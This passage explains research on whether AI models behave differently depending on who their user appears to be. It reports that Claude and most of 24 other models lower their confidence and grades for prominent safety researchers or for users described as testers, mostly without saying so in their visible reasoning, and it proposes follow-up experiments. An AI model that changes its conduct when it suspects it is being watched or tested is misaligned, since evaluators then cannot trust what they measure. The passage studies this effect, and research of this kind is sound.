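Everything so far concerns roles or strangers, but a model may also have learned about specific well-known people in training. In August 2026, Zhong, Raghunathan and colleagues published *User Awareness in Frontier Models* on the blog of Transluce, the research organisation behind the SynthSys decoder. They tested whether Claude behaves differently when its user appears to be someone it learned about in training.

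Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, puts the email address of the user's account into the model's context. The researchers varied that address, the name of the working folder and a memory file containing the user's name and occupation. They used 280 identities in four groups of 70:

- prominent people in AI, including 23 safety or alignment researchers
- invented people with the same employers as the first group, called affiliation twins
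- celebrities from outside AI, such as athletes and actors
- invented members of the general US population, whose average served as the baseline

In a preliminary check, the researchers gave Claude Sonnet 4.6 the names and occupations of famous users and asked it about each one. It recalled specific achievements for 61 to 71% of them, though it sometimes added that the user might be a different person with the same name.

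Every identity then received the same items, about 100 per task, and none of the right answers depended on who was asking. In one item, Claude had to decide whether to give a food voucher to a starving person who was not on the approved list, then state how confident it was that it would really act that way. Claude Sonnet 4.6 did the grading, and the newer Sonnet 5 did the other tasks.

| Task | Measure | Average shift for prominent AI figures |
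|---|---|---|
| Predict its own conduct in a dilemma | Confidence in the prediction | −1.4 percentage points |
| Judge whether it could solve a very hard exam question | Estimated chance of success | −1.5 percentage points |
| Grade an assistant's reply | Score out of 10 | −0.11 points |
| Answer a request that might be harmful | Rate of refusal | Little change |

Claude was also more likely to reason before answering these users, by 4 percentage points on the dilemmas and 10 on the borderline requests. These average shifts are too small for a user to notice, but a few people produced much larger ones. When the user was Amanda Askell, who leads the training of Claude's character, Claude's confidence in its own conduct fell by 5.0 points, nearly eight times the standard deviation among ordinary users. Safety researchers made up fewer than a tenth of the identities but had the five largest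 overall effects and eight of the ten largest. Zhong and colleagues stress that these are responses to a name, and they found no evidence that any of these people sought special treatment.

The results on suspicion are less certain. Claude treated Askell's borderline requests as suspicious 7.3 points less often than average, and those of the linguist Emily Bender 14 points more often. But each identity received only one reply per request, and the published noise estimates imply that ordinary users varied by about 3 points. The reduction for Askell also depended on the email address. It was 11 points with one she has made public and only 3.3 with one the researchers made up, although her name was in the memory file both times. Her effect on Claude's confidence was about the same with either address.

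### Employer, expertise or the person

Claude might have been reacting to an AI company's address, to fame, or to signs of expertise. The affiliation twins, which test the first possibility, shifted Claude's answers in the same direction as their famous counterparts but by less, so the employer explains part of the effect and the name adds to it. Celebrities from outside AI barely changed Claude's confidence in its own conduct, which suggests that fame alone has little effect.

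To test expertise, the researchers described 32 of the invented users in different ways. Describing a user as someone who tests Claude for misaligned behaviour reduced Claude's confidence by 3.82 points, more than prominent AI figures' names did on average. With reasoning switched off, the description kept 45% of its effect (1.70 points), while prominent names kept 80 to 83% of theirs. A stated job therefore seems to lower Claude's confidence largely by leading it to reason about the user or about being tested, while the effect of a recognised name mostly doesn't depend on such reasoning.

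Zhong and colleagues had another model check Claude's visible reasoning in 14,066 trials, drawn from the identities with the most extreme shifts. It found a reference to who the user was in only 0.84% of them, and a suspicion of being tested in 1.5%. The researchers could see only summaries of these Claude models' reasoning, and the summaries may leave out brief mentions. But the effect of names persisted without any reasoning, so it cannot depend entirely on thoughts the summaries omitted.

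The researchers then compared 24 models from six families, using Askell and two invented people. Each invented person appeared once with an Anthropic address and once with a Gmail address. Confidence was lower with Askell's name than with the Gmail users in 22 of the 24 models, and the drop was statistically significant in 16. Grades fell in 21 or 22 models, depending on how the researchers presented the reply, and the drop was significant in about half. No model shifted significantly the other way. An Anthropic address alone also affected many models, though less strongly and consistently.

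Older models often mentioned the user in their reasoning. GLM-4.6, for example, did so in 64% of traces. The latest GPT and Claude models did so in less than 3%, but the effects on behaviour had not disappeared. Gemini 3.5 Flash was an exception among recent models, at 63%.

A repeat with all 280 identities on GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, casts some doubt on the idea that the largest shifts come from recognising someone. The averages moved in the same direction, and safety researchers, counting invented ones, again took eight of the top ten places. Eliezer Yudkowsky came first this time and Askell 45th. "Angel Diaz", an invented person with an address at Redwood Research, a safety organisation, came second. Since no model can have read about Diaz, a large shift for one identity may come from an employer, from chance or from some association with the name. Only comparisons like those with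 the twins can show that recognition adds to it.

The effects also seem to depend on how much a task leaves to judgement. In early trials, Claude showed no clear effect on more objective tasks, such as deciding whether a transcript contained reward hacking (exploiting flaws in how a task is scored). Three of four detailed marking guides also removed the gap in grades.

### Is there a representation of "this person"?

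Zhong and colleagues measured only behaviour, so the internal cause is unknown. Claude might represent its user as a particular individual and adapt to her, or Askell's name might make certain kinds of language more likely, whoever it belongs to. Her name probably appears in training text near discussions of Claude's character and of how sure a model can be about itself, which contain a lot of hedging. Henry's koalas affected Michael's favourite food in much the same way.

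Comparing two versions of the memory file could separate these explanations. One would say that the user is Amanda Askell, and the other that the user is an accountant whose neighbour is Amanda Askell. If Claude lost as much confidence with the second version, the name would be enough to cause the effect even when it isn't the user's. If only the first version had the effect, Claude must have connected the name to its user, and activation patching in an open-weight model could trace where that happens.

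Most users have no such record in a model's training data, so the model has to build its representation of them from the conversation itself. The experiments on binding show that a model can attach facts to a named individual, and those on emotions show that it can assign an emotional state to the right speaker and recover it later. None of these experiments tests whether the model combines such facts and states into one representation of a user that stays the same when the user's traits, mood and role in the conversation change.

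Such a test would need two people who differ in little except what they want. Suppose twin sisters, both nurses, use one account to plan their mother's care. Anna has told the assistant that she wants to keep their mother at home, and Beth has said that she prefers a care home. Later one of them gives her name, mentions that she has left nursing, and asks for help with a letter to the doctor. The role label and most of the traits don't distinguish the sisters, and the one changed trait shouldn't affect whose wishes the letter follows. The researchers could then swap the sisters' binding IDs, as Feng and Steinhardt did with Alice and Bob. If the letter and the advice on money and visits all switched to the other sister's wishes, the model would be using a representation of an individual to determine whose wishes it follows.
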